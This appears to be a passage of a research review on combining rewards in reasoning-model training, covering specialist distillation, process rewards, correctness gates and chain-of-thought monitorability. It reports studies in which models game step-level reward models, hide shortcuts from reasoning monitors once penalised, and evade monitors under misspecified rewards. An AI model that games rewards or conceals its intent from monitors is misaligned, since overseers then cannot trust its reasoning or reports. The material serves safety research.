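In the second experiment, the priority order was correctness, valid reasoning steps, verification, efficiency and conciseness. One specialist covered the first two criteria, and each of the other three had its own. The GDPO and gated models were the same as in the first experiment, since their quality reward already included these aspects of reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy | Valid steps | Verification | Efficiency | Conciseness |
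|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid-steps specialist | 100% | 100% | 7.7% | −8.9% | 13.0% |
| LMOPD | 90.6% | 88.6% | −6.8% | −2.4% | 28.0% |
| LMOPD without projection | 54.0% | 69.5% | −18.4% | 4.3% | 39.7% |
| Random assignment of teachers | −53.7% | −2.0% | −39.6% | 53.8% | 75.6% |
| Averaged parameters, equal | 31.4% | 51.6% | −2.3% | 28.7% | 40.2% |
| Correctness gate | 57.1% | 55.7% | 3.2% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
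| GDPO, equal weights | −373.4% | −265.0% | −161.5% | 95.1% | 182.1% |
| GDPO, 25:1:1 for correctness | −25.7% | 5.6% | −35.6% | 36.0% | 46.3% |

Averaging the parameters with double weight on the valid-steps specialist gave 30.5% for accuracy, 63.5% for valid steps and less than 30% for everything else.

LMOPD again did best on the top two criteria but did not improve on the next two. Verification became slightly worse than in the starting model, and the change in efficiency was within the margin of error. The three lower specialists together supervised only about 14% of rollouts. LMOPD's results resemble those of the valid-steps specialist, with somewhat more conciseness and slightly less verification.

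Training for one criterion could worsen others. The verification specialist improved accuracy almost as much as the valid-steps specialist did, but it wrote longer and less efficient responses. The efficiency specialist lowered accuracy to 62.9% and made verification much worse. Projection mattered here because more rollouts went to specialists lower in the priority order. It raised retained accuracy from 54.0% to 90.6% and recovered part of the loss in verification, but it reduced efficiency and conciseness.

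Retained gains from the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the best specialist, which sets the 100% mark, changed. The retained gain in conciseness fell from 46.9% to 28.0%, but the raw score rose from 0.798 to 0.800. The efficiency specialist wrote much shorter responses than the conciseness specialist, so 100% now meant a larger improvement. Accuracy also rose, from 74.5% to 74.8%, while its retained gain fell.

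The figure for valid steps also depends on which specialist is used as the standard. Jang and colleagues used the valid-steps specialist, which scored 0.812, although the verification specialist scored 0.826 on valid steps. Measured against that higher score, LMOPD retained 71% of the gain instead of 88.6%.

### How secure the differences are

The accuracy percentages magnify small differences. The best specialist improved accuracy by only 3.3 points in the first experiment and 4.1 in the second, so one percentage point of accuracy equals 30 points of retained gain in the first and 25 in the second. The standard errors for LMOPD's retained accuracy are about 15 points in both experiments, and they reflect variation between sampled responses, not between training runs. Two of the three tests come from AIME, which has only 30 problems a year.

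Jang and colleagues repeated only the two-specialist LMOPD run. The three runs retained 89.4%, 102.9% and 120.2% of the accuracy gain. They retained between 46.9% and 52.8% of the conciseness gain, so the small improvement in conciseness over the capability specialist seems to be real. Their accuracy averaged 74.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The gated model, which was trained only once, scored 1.1 points lower, which suggests but doesn't establish that it is less accurate.

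The difference in reasoning quality is much clearer. LMOPD scored 0.772 and the gated model 0.739, while the three LMOPD runs varied by less than 0.005. But the judge's scores were also used as a training reward, so part of this gain could come from the model learning to write what the judge prefers.

LMOPD also had more training. Its two specialists were trained for 300 steps each before the student's 40 steps of distillation, whereas the gated and GDPO models had 300 steps each in total. For the top two criteria, it may be fairest to compare those models with the capability specialist, which also had 300 steps and nearly matched LMOPD on all three criteria. A developer who cared mainly about accuracy and reasoning quality could have stopped after training that specialist.

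All the experiments used mathematics problems, a proprietary model and private training data. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a strict order can leave later specialists with too few rollouts, and suggest giving each specialist a minimum share or relaxing the checks. Either change would help the lower criteria by weakening the priority order.

### Merging specialists without a ranking

*SMOPD* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) combines specialist teachers without ranking them. It first trains one teacher per reward, using GDPO with very unequal weights. The student then learns to match an equal mixture of the teachers' probabilities at every token of its own responses. It also trains using GDPO with equal weights, which rewards each response as a whole.

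The main example is a reward too rare to learn from. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to call software tools accurately and in a required format, which it hardly ever produced at first. When the probability p of success is very small, the share of groups with both successes and failures is about G × p, where G is the number of rollouts per group. With eight rollouts and a success rate of 0.2%, fewer than 2% of groups provide any signal about format. GDPO with equal weights ended with 8.8% of responses in the right format. Giving format a weight of 0.9 raised this to 97.5%, as did SMOPD, and neither changed accuracy much. The higher weight was therefore enough to fix the format, but SMOPD did better on API-Bank, a separate tool-calling benchmark, scoring 87.1% against 80.2% for the format teacher and 83.6% for GDPO.

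Group size may have caused much of the original failure. Zheng and colleagues trained the same model on the same kind of task, using 2,048 responses per step and varying the group size. GDPO learned the format slowly and inconsistently with small groups but reliably with groups of 16 and 32. With Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO and GDPO already reached 97.5%, and SMOPD made little difference. On the main test, which has only 80 prompts, SMOPD's combined score for accuracy and format was 2.738, compared with 2.728 for GDPO and 2.758 for GRPO.

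SMOPD also worked when the rewards conflicted. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to be helpful and harmless, as scored by two reward models. The student scored 5.12 for helpfulness and 6.18 for harmlessness. The teachers for each criterion scored 5.15 and 6.18, and GDPO scored 4.99 and 6.01. The gains were smaller for the other two models and almost disappeared for Llama-3.2-3B. Distillation alone brought the 7B student only slightly above its teachers' average scores, and most of its lead came from adding the GDPO signal.

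They also tried giving more influence to the teacher whose reward the student was failing, which resembles how LMOPD chooses teachers, but without a priority order. This did not consistently improve on an equal mixture. In LMOPD, choosing teachers by priority raised the average retained gain over random assignment by 28.7 points with two specialists and by 23.0 points with four. However, random assignment is a weaker alternative than an equal mixture, because each rollout learns from one arbitrary teacher. Jang and colleagues didn't test an equal mixture, so it is unclear how much of LMOPD's advantage comes from the ranking. The ranking probably matters most when a lower-priority specialist badly damages a higher-priority criterion, as the efficiency specialist damaged accuracy.

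## Does rewarding reasoning quality improve the reasoning?

When training raises a reasoning-quality score, the reasoning may have improved, or the model may only have learned to write what scores well. Jang and colleagues' experiments couldn't separate these explanations, because the same judge model supplied the training reward and measured quality. The evidence is stronger when researchers evaluate with a different model, and stronger still when they also use a different definition of quality. By that standard, two studies show fairly convincingly that training can make reasoning shorter and better organised, but the evidence that it makes individual steps more valid is weaker.

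### How right answers come with wrong steps

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports how often a reward for the final answer, which treats every step in a solution alike, would reward wrong steps or penalize right ones in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. It found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with a correct answer, and 49.9% were right in solutions with a wrong answer.

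In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted such flaws into six types. They studied a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on final answers. The most common flaw was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. In other cases, the model generalised from a few examples, assumed something it should have proved, or made a slip that didn't affect the answer. Sometimes an invalid method gave the right number by coincidence, as when cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4. In the remaining type, which they call a miracle step, the correct result suddenly appears after reasoning that doesn't lead to it.

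Memorised answers may explain many of the miracle steps. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most probable candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other flaws. If the model can recall an answer from its earlier training, rewarding correctness reinforces the recall and whatever text came before it.

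Larger models also reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions for which all of the small model's correct answers had relied on unsound reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. Reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and in 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary questions, because the selection favoured problems prone to shortcuts.

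### How models game the scorers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on AIME problems, using only the score from a step-level reward model. The score rose above 0.9 out of 1, while accuracy stayed below 4%. They found that 43% of the reward gain was stylistic.

Tiwari and colleagues tried two reward models, and the model they trained learned to exploit each one differently. It wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning with a reward model from Skywork, and wrote very little with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which left almost nothing to mark as wrong. They may have encouraged this brevity by using the lowest score of any step as the Qwen reward, since every extra step was another chance to lose reward. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes similar behaviour, with some models learning to give trivial responses and another putting its whole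 solution into one long step. Which behaviour a model learned seemed to depend mainly on how the reward model's training data had been labelled.

Tests on fixed text can miss these weaknesses. Rephrasing or padding a solution usually changed either reward model's score by less than 0.1. But when Tiwari and colleagues paired solutions with unrelated questions, the Qwen reward model's scores mostly stayed high. They also searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The strings raised a small Skywork reward model's score from 0.24 to 0.95 but lowered the Qwen model's score. Yet a model trained with the Qwen model as its source of reward still learned to exploit it.

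*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates rewards for final answers as the hardest to game, because they depend on a known correct answer. Judge models that read the whole solution have a further weakness. The answer key didn't clearly help Yeadon and colleagues' judges assess correct answers, and those are the only answers a quality score can affect when there is a correctness gate.

### Adding the score or using it as a filter

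A developer can add the process score to the reward for correctness, or use it only to choose which responses to train on. Ye and colleagues compared the two. In their method, the model generates eight responses to a problem, and a filter called PROF keeps four, split as evenly as possible between right and wrong answers. PROF keeps the right answers with the highest process scores and the wrong answers with the lowest. The reward still depends only on the final answer. Another version of PROF chooses the wrong answers at random.

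The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 37.2% | 49.9% | 23.6% |
| Process score added to the reward | 35.3% | 47.3% | 15.7% |
| PROF, filtering right answers only | 40.2% | 50.6% | 25.4% |
| PROF, filtering right and wrong answers | 39.6% | 51.7% | 22.7% |

Adding the process score lowered accuracy for all three models. Ye and colleagues mainly used the same Qwen reward model that Tiwari and colleagues tested, but averaged its step scores instead of taking the lowest. Averaging lets a model raise its score by adding safe, repetitive steps. Responses in the blended run on the 7B model did become long and repetitive.

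Filtering leaves less to gain from such padding. A wrong answer with an inflated process score is more likely to drop out of training, and a right one can't earn more than any other right answer. Some incentive to pad remains, because right answers with high process scores are more likely to stay in. This may be why accuracy rose and then fell as Ye and colleagues generated more responses while keeping only four. Generating extra responses takes computing time, but PROF kept a lead of almost two points when they matched total computing time.

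The filter is only moderately good at finding flawed reasoning. In the sample where Claude found flaws in 26.28% of correct answers, discarding the half with the lowest process scores removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% expected from discarding half at random. The share of flawed answers among those kept fell from 26% to about 18%, and nearly two thirds of the discarded answers were sound.

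After training, Ye and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for flaws in correct answers to the test problems. It found flaws in 8% of the answers from the model trained only on correctness and 6% of those from the PROF model. This is independent evidence, because Claude wasn't used in the training. But they don't state how many answers they audited, and it would take about 1,250 from each model to distinguish 8% from 6% with 95% confidence. They also didn't audit the blended model, so the audit can't show whether filtering produces sounder reasoning than adding the scores.

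Ordinary training on correctness may have reduced flaws much more than the filter did. The flaw rate was 26% before reinforcement learning and 8% after, but the two figures come from different sets of problems.

Ye and colleagues also restarted each solution from its intermediate steps and measured how often a new continuation reached the right answer. Continuations from PROF's steps did so more often on all five benchmarks, but a step can help a model reach the answer without following logically from the steps before it.

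### Testing the correctness gate

*H2R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) compared a quality reward with a hard correctness gate, a soft gate and no gate. Each problem has three linked questions, the last of which usually asks for a proof. The prompts included solutions to the earlier questions as hints during training but not during testing. OpenAI's o3-mini judged whether each answer was correct and scored the reasoning from 1 to 5 in whole numbers. With the hard gate, a wrong answer earned 0 and a right one earned between 0.7 and 1, depending on the reasoning score. With the soft gate, a wrong answer could still earn something. With no gate, the reward was a weighted sum.

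| Gate | Accuracy | Problems solved, out of 46 | Mean process score | Wrong answers with a process score of at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 21 | 3.89 | 0.0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 19 | 3.45 | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 18 | 3.21 | 34.2% |

The order is as expected, but the hard gate's lead is only two or three problems. Three hard-gated runs with different random seeds solved 20, 21 and 22 problems. Changing the other reward settings while keeping the hard gate gave accuracies as low as 39.37%, about the same as with no gate.

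Tu and colleagues call the last column the reward-hacking rate and credit the hard gate with eliminating it. However, the 0% can't be a measurement of the same responses as the other columns. The gate changes the reward for a wrong answer but not the judge's process score, and the judging rules allow a wrong answer a score of up to 3. If no wrong answer had scored 3, the highest possible mean would be

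0.4565 × 5 + 0.5435 × 2 = 3.37

even with a perfect 5 for every right answer. To reach the reported mean of 3.89, at least 96% of the wrong answers would have needed a 3. The 0% probably refers to the reward instead. Under a hard gate, no wrong answer can earn anything for its reasoning, but that follows from the definition and says nothing about what the model learned to write.

The experiment was also a narrow test of the gate, because Tu and colleagues generated only two responses per problem. If one is right and the other wrong, the right one gets the higher reward with or without the gate, and GRPO's usual normalisation makes the pair's advantages the same either way. If both are right, the gate is open and changes nothing. The gate therefore matters only when both are wrong, because an ungated reward would then reinforce the one with the better process score. Avoiding that seems sensible,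 but an experiment with larger groups would also test how the gate affects the balance between right and wrong answers.

The same judge decided correctness in training and in the test, so even the accuracy figures aren't independent. Tu and colleagues checked their results for different kinds of hints with two other judges and a small human audit, which mostly agreed with o3-mini, but they didn't repeat that check for the gates.

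The paper also doesn't provide much evidence that the process score itself helped. Models trained on the same reward with hints from unrelated problems did about as well as models trained without hints, so the large gains elsewhere in the paper seem to come from relevant hints.

He, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*, reduce the process reward gradually instead of using a gate. For correct solutions, they multiply it by the share of solutions in the group that are correct, so it is weakest on hard problems and strongest on those the model has mastered. They also merge consecutive correct steps and reward them once, which removes the incentive to repeat safe steps. A 7B model gained 6.67 percentage points on AIME 2024, equivalent to two of its 30 problems. This suggests that the method improves accuracy, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the reasoning became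 more valid.

### Comparing the reasoning with a known solution

A reference solution gives the scorer something more definite to check against. *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) requires the model to state a result after every step, and a program compares these results with those in a verified solution. The model can't raise its score through persuasive wording, as it might with a judge, and repeated steps earn nothing.

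A problem may have several valid solutions, but this reward favors those that match the reference. A correct, properly formatted answer earns 0.35, plus up to 0.8625 for matching the reference. A five-step solution that matches at every step earns about 1.21, while an equally valid one that matches only at the final result earns 0.52. Li and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with the reference doesn't prove the reasoning is valid, and they evaluate their models by answer accuracy.

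Mang and colleagues give a judge model a rubric for each problem, so it can check for specific flaws without requiring one method. They measured how often a model found at least one solution with both a correct answer and sound reasoning in 1,024 attempts at an AIME 2024 problem. The rate was 26.7% after training on correctness alone and 62.6% after training with the rubrics. Miracle steps, where a solution jumps to a correct answer without a valid derivation, fell by 71%.

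These are large gains on a measure that requires valid reasoning. But Mang and colleagues based the rubrics on the same list of flaws that they used to analyse the results, so their experiment shows only that training reduced the flaws it targeted. Showing that the reasoning improved more generally would require an audit that uses a different definition of flawed reasoning.

### Rewarding progress before the model succeeds

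In the first stage of *SCOPE-RL*, Liu and colleagues reward partial progress on hard problems without needing a judge to assess the reasoning. If fewer than half of the eight responses to a problem are correct, the model tries again with a prompt that adds a series of sub-questions. A program then checks the response against the sub-questions' answers, which aren't in the prompt.

Half of the reward depends on how many sub-questions the model answers correctly before its first mistake. The other half requires every sub-answer and the final answer to be correct. With four sub-questions, a model that gets the first two right and the third wrong earns 0.25, even if its final answer is correct. Because counting stops at the first mistake, the model earns no credit for later answers that it may have guessed.

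The order of the sub-answers mattered a lot. Adding the sub-questions but rewarding only the final answer raised average accuracy by 1.8 points over ordinary GRPO. Rewarding each sub-answer added another 2.6 points, and stopping the credit at the first mistake added 5.7. The share of steps that an evaluation judge rated useful also rose, from 56.8% to 60.7%, although the reward had no term for usefulness.

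The training then returns to the original problems and adds a gated quality reward. GPT-4.1-mini labels each step of a correct solution as useful, mechanical (routine calculation), redundant, an unnecessary reversal, or wrong. The reward is

share of useful steps × penalties for the other labels × a factor that falls as the number of steps grows

This formula puts little weight on validity. A correct solution with 14 useful steps and six mechanical ones receives a reward of 0.273. Getting one of the mechanical steps wrong lowers the reward by 1.8%, while leaving that step out raises it by 6.5%, because a larger share of the remaining steps is useful. The model therefore gets a higher reward for skipping a routine calculation than for doing it correctly.

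Liu and colleagues evaluated the models with Gemini 3 Flash, which had no part in the training. The share of useful steps rose again, from 60.7% to 64.5%, so about half of the total improvement over GRPO came from the quality reward and half from the verified sub-answers. However, the evaluation used the same five labels as the reward, so it still relied on the reward's definition of a useful step.

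A simpler quality reward, in which the judge gave the whole solution a single score, did almost as well on this measure, with 64.1% useful steps. But it led to lower accuracy and to responses about 25% longer.

In a more independent test, three mathematicians compared 200 pairs of correct solutions, one from the GRPO model and one from the fully trained SCOPE-RL model. By majority vote, they preferred SCOPE-RL's solution overall in 141 pairs. Its lead was largest for conciseness, at 144 to 56, and smallest for logical coherence, at 119 to 81. This is good evidence that its solutions were better to read. But the mathematicians didn't count false steps, and comparing only the GRPO model with the fully trained model doesn't separate the effect of the quality reward from that of the sub-questions.

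The quality reward may also have made the model's solutions less varied. On one half of AIME 2025, the model solved 14 of 15 problems at least once in 128 attempts before the second stage of training, and 12 of 15 after it. A difference of two problems could be due to chance.

### Letting the model rewrite its own reasoning

In *Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement* (AAAI 2026), Yao, Huang and colleagues train a model on rewrites of its own reasoning, without scoring the reasoning. The model writes four responses to a problem. If all four are correct, it rewrites their chains of thought to be more organised, coherent and accurate, then answers again from the rewritten versions. If these answers are also correct, the rewritten responses earn a reward of 1 and the originals earn 0. If any response is wrong, the reward depends only on correctness.

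The method therefore puts correctness first and uses the groups that give ordinary GRPO no training signal. It added only about 10% to the training time. Yao and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, which was not used in training, to score responses for excessive, insufficient, repetitive and disorganised thinking. They converted the results to a scale with a maximum of 100. The table shows changes from the original models, averaged over four benchmarks. TOPS is another method that trains models to prefer short correct answers.

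| Training | 8B accuracy | 8B tokens | 8B judge score | 4B accuracy | 4B tokens | 4B judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.0 | −8% | −0.1 | −0.3 | −9% | +1.5 |
| Arora and Zanette's length penalty | +0.3 | −30% | +2.9 | −0.1 | −37% | +6.2 |
| TOPS | −0.4 | −42% | +2.6 | −2.5 | −45% | +6.5 |
| Self-rewriting | +0.6 | −46% | +7.2 | +0.4 | −45% | +10.3 |

Self-rewriting raised the judge's score more than any other method while keeping accuracy about the same. Some of this gain probably comes from shorter responses, since methods that only shorten responses also raised the score. On the 4B model, TOPS removed the same share of tokens as self-rewriting and gained 6.5 points, so shortening could account for well over half of self-rewriting's 10.3-point gain. On the 8B model, TOPS gained only 2.6 points for a similar reduction, so rewriting itself could account for more of the gain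 there.

The rewriting prompt didn't mention length or the four faults that the judge looked for, which makes this evaluation more independent than SCOPE-RL's, which used shared labels. But the four faults don't include false steps. Yao and colleagues also scored some rewritten texts directly and found the largest improvements in repetition and organisation. The results support rewriting as a way to make reasoning clearer and shorter, but its effect on validity remains uncertain.

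### Readability and DeepSeek's language reward

Readability can be a separate goal. Although DeepSeek's language-consistency reward slightly lowered performance, Guo and colleagues kept it because people found the text easier to read. A 2025 study by Qi and colleagues, which Yao and colleagues cite, also found that controlling the language of the reasoning reduces accuracy.

Using the same measure for training and evaluation is less of a problem when a developer wants the reasoning to be in one language, because the share of words in that language measures this almost directly.

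GRPO's normalisation may contribute to the loss in performance, because it can magnify small differences in this reward, as it does with a small length term. Suppose four responses are all correct, three are entirely in English, and one has a foreign word in every fifty. The last response then gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as a wrong answer would get among three right ones.

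## Should the chain of thought be graded at all?

Weighted sums and priority orders can both include a score for the chain of thought, but a developer can also leave it out and reward only the result. The main reason to leave it out is safety. A second model, called a monitor, can read the reasoning for signs that the first model is cheating on a task or deceiving its user. This works only if the reasoning is a usable record of how the first model reached its answer, and rewarding a model for how its reasoning reads may make that record less reliable.

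Researchers call this property monitorability. A common measure multiplies the share of misbehaviour the monitor flags by the share of normal behaviour it does not flag. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 10% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags at random half the time scores 0.25.

### Why OpenAI leaves reasoning ungraded

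OpenAI has a policy against directly grading the chain of thought when it trains reasoning models. The policy follows from experiments in its *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), where penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught models to hide their intent. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), also from OpenAI, argues more generally that reasoning is likely to stay informative when only the result is rewarded. The model can then write anything in its reasoning without losing reward, and training favours whatever reasoning best helps it reach a rewarded answer.

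An example shows how grading changes the incentives. Suppose a model's honest attempts at a coding task succeed 30% of the time, but it can also take a shortcut that always passes the tests without doing what the user wanted. The table gives the average reward for each approach.

| Reward | Honest attempt | Shortcut mentioned in the reasoning | Shortcut not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
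| Tests, minus 0.5 if the reasoning mentions a shortcut | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The same penalty behind a correctness gate | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Better tests that catch 80% of shortcuts | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the penalty, the model scores highest by taking the shortcut and not mentioning it. Ranking correctness first doesn't help, because a shortcut that passes the tests counts as correct. A smaller penalty may not help either. If all eight rollouts in a group pass and the monitor penalises one, GRPO's normalisation gives that one an advantage of −2.65 whatever the size of the penalty. Of the four rewards, only the one with better tests makes honest work the best choice.

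### What happened when developers graded reasoning by accident

Google has published the most direct evidence from a developer's own training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

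*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% is the fall in how often the model used terms related to shortcuts. Over the same period, features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it discussed fell by only about a tenth. In that case, the drop in shortcut-related terms would have been a very poor guide to how often the model took shortcuts.

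In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in open discussion. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, since models often find more of them as training continues.

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its judge models, or graders, had accidentally been able to read the chain of thought during the training of released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept its policy.

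The AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence before publication. According to its *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found monitorability unaffected, but didn't do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

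The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models. The remaining doubt is about rare but important statements. Suppose a model mentioned harmful goals in 0.1% of the rollouts that the affected grader scored, and the grader marked down only those. The grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's rollouts, so this would affect about one rollout in 67,000. (The review's own figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model could learn to stop making such statements while its general monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such evidence at perhaps 3%.

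Even weak pressure on the reasoning is hard to dismiss when there is so much training. Redwood guesses that the whole run may have used ten trillion tokens. If seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the affected grader's scores, which OpenAI's comparison couldn't rule out, the changed scores would cover about 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI responded with experiments that deliberately put pressure on reasoning. All but one used more affected samples than any of the released models had, and the properties OpenAI examined didn't change much. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, but expects other properties to change at different speeds.

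Redwood's estimate also assumes that weak pressure adds up in proportion to its share of the variation in reward. GRPO's normalisation could make this assumption false, because it magnifies small differences between rollouts whose rewards are otherwise equal.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that graders could see the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on monitorability, so preserving it wasn't a top priority for the company.

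The Google and OpenAI results are compatible. Google's penalty targeted the behaviour a monitor would look for, while the reasoning shown to OpenAI's graders apparently had little effect on their scores. The damage probably depends on how much the reasoning affects the reward and on what the grader penalises.

### Rewards on reasoning that may help

Some rewards on reasoning could make it easier to monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, begin with a limit on what any monitor can gain. Let δ be the improvement in accuracy when an ideal monitor reads the reasoning as well as the prompt. They prove that

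0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2I)

where I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the property the monitor is looking for, given the prompt. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. If it is zero, reading the chain of thought doesn't help.

Developers often don't know in advance which kind of misbehaviour to look for, so Anwar and colleagues reward reasoning that is informative about the model's output in general. For each rollout they calculate

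log p(output given its own reasoning) − log [average p(output given each chain of thought in the group)]

Suppose a group has four rollouts. The first output has a probability of 0.8 given its own chain of thought, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 given the other three. The average is 0.3, so the score is log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. If the output had a probability of 0.8 given any of the four, the score would be 0, because the reasoning would make no difference. The method adjusts the score for output length, multiplies it by a weight, caps it and adds it to the task reward, so the total reward is a weighted sum with one capped term.

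In one test, the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics problems with a checker that also accepted any negative number. The model received extra reward when a monitor model found no sign of cheating in its reasoning. It learned to pass the monitor's check while still using the loophole. Adding the information reward reduced the cheating and made the reasoning more transparent. The information reward could preserve monitorability as well as a reward that used the correct labels to favor reasoning that led the monitor to the right verdict.

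Unlike a monitor's penalty, this reward doesn't favour innocent-sounding content. A model that states its plan to use a loophole makes its output easier to predict, which can raise its score. But the experiments used loopholes created on purpose, and a high score doesn't guarantee monitorability. Anwar and colleagues prove that reasoning can be informative about the output without helping a monitor detect the property it is checking for.

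By the same logic, DeepSeek's language-consistency reward is probably fairly safe, since it depends on word counts and not on the argument. Rewards for valid steps are riskier. A judge would mark down a model for admitting that it had remembered an answer, so the model could get a higher reward by presenting a derivation it hadn't used to find the answer. The experiments on reasoning quality in the previous section mainly measured accuracy and text quality, so they don't show how often this happens.

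### How reasoning changes when nobody grades it

Training still affects the chain of thought when the reward leaves it out, because the same model writes the reasoning and the answer, and GRPO reinforces the tokens of both. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI laboratories, warns that training can put some pressure on reasoning even when it isn't graded. It also suggests that much more training on results alone could make reasoning drift away from readable English.

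A faulty reward for results can be enough to make misbehaviour hard to detect. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on three tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In the first, the model was told to stay within a word limit but rewarded for exceeding it. In the second, it was told to compare two responses fairly but rewarded for preferring Google's Gemini over Anthropic's Claude. In the third, it was told to write correct code but rewarded for programs that passed some tests and failed others. For comparison, they trained the same models with rewards that matched the instructions.

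The models with faulty rewards misbehaved in 87% of responses on average, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor reading their reasoning flagged only 18% of the misbehaviour, although no reward had ever depended on the reasoning. The average monitorability score was 0.13 or 0.17, depending on the definition. These faulty rewards were more perverse than most real mistakes because they directly rewarded disobeying the prompt, so an ordinary gap in a test suite might do less damage.

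Yan and Hewitt improved monitorability without grading the reasoning. They collected rollouts with different rewards, had a language model describe what the reward seemed to favour, and put that description in the prompt during training. The models then discussed the actual reward more openly, and monitorability rose by 24 percentage points on one measure and 42 on the other. The method makes flaws in the reward easier to see but doesn't correct them.

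Other parts of the training objective may also affect whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model does. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in a coding environment despite instructions not to. One run had a KL penalty, which is meant to stabilise training by discouraging a model from moving far from its original probabilities. The reasoning was unfaithful in that run and faithful in the run without the penalty. There was only one run of each kind, so the penalty may not have caused the difference.

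Training on results can also improve monitorability, especially early on. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) studied this pattern in two small models trained with rewards only for correctness and format. It mainly tested whether a monitor could tell when a hint in the prompt had influenced the answer. The table shows changes in the monitorability score, averaged over the models.

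| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types combined | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column probably overstates the early gains slightly, because it uses the best checkpoint from that period. The differences between kinds of data are more useful to a developer. Adding a final stage of instruction-following tasks raised the highest score from 0.542 to 0.639 for one model and from 0.420 to 0.566 for the other. A developer can therefore improve monitorability by changing the training problems, without grading the chain of thought.

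It is less clear that the models came to rely more on their written reasoning. As monitorability improved, the models paid more attention to the prompt, while attention from the answer to the reasoning tended to be lower. Xiong and colleagues warn that a model could score well by responding closely to the prompt without basing its answer on its reasoning. A second test, which altered the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed, agreed well with the main score for one model but less consistently for the other.

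### What this means for length terms

A length term affects how much reasoning there is to read, even though it doesn't depend on the content of that reasoning. OpenAI found that models are generally easier to monitor when they reason for longer, and lists limits on time or tokens among the ways training could reduce monitorability.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito reached a similar conclusion with a different measure in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. They collected roughly 85,000 chains of thought from 12 openly available models. They gave two much weaker models the first few per cent of a correct chain of thought, then progressively more of it, and recorded how often the weaker models reached the right answer. The average over these points is the "transfer utility", which is high when the reasoning contains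 the steps that a weaker model needs. The table shows six of the models, with the shortest reasoning and the highest transfer utility each ranked first.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for short reasoning | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
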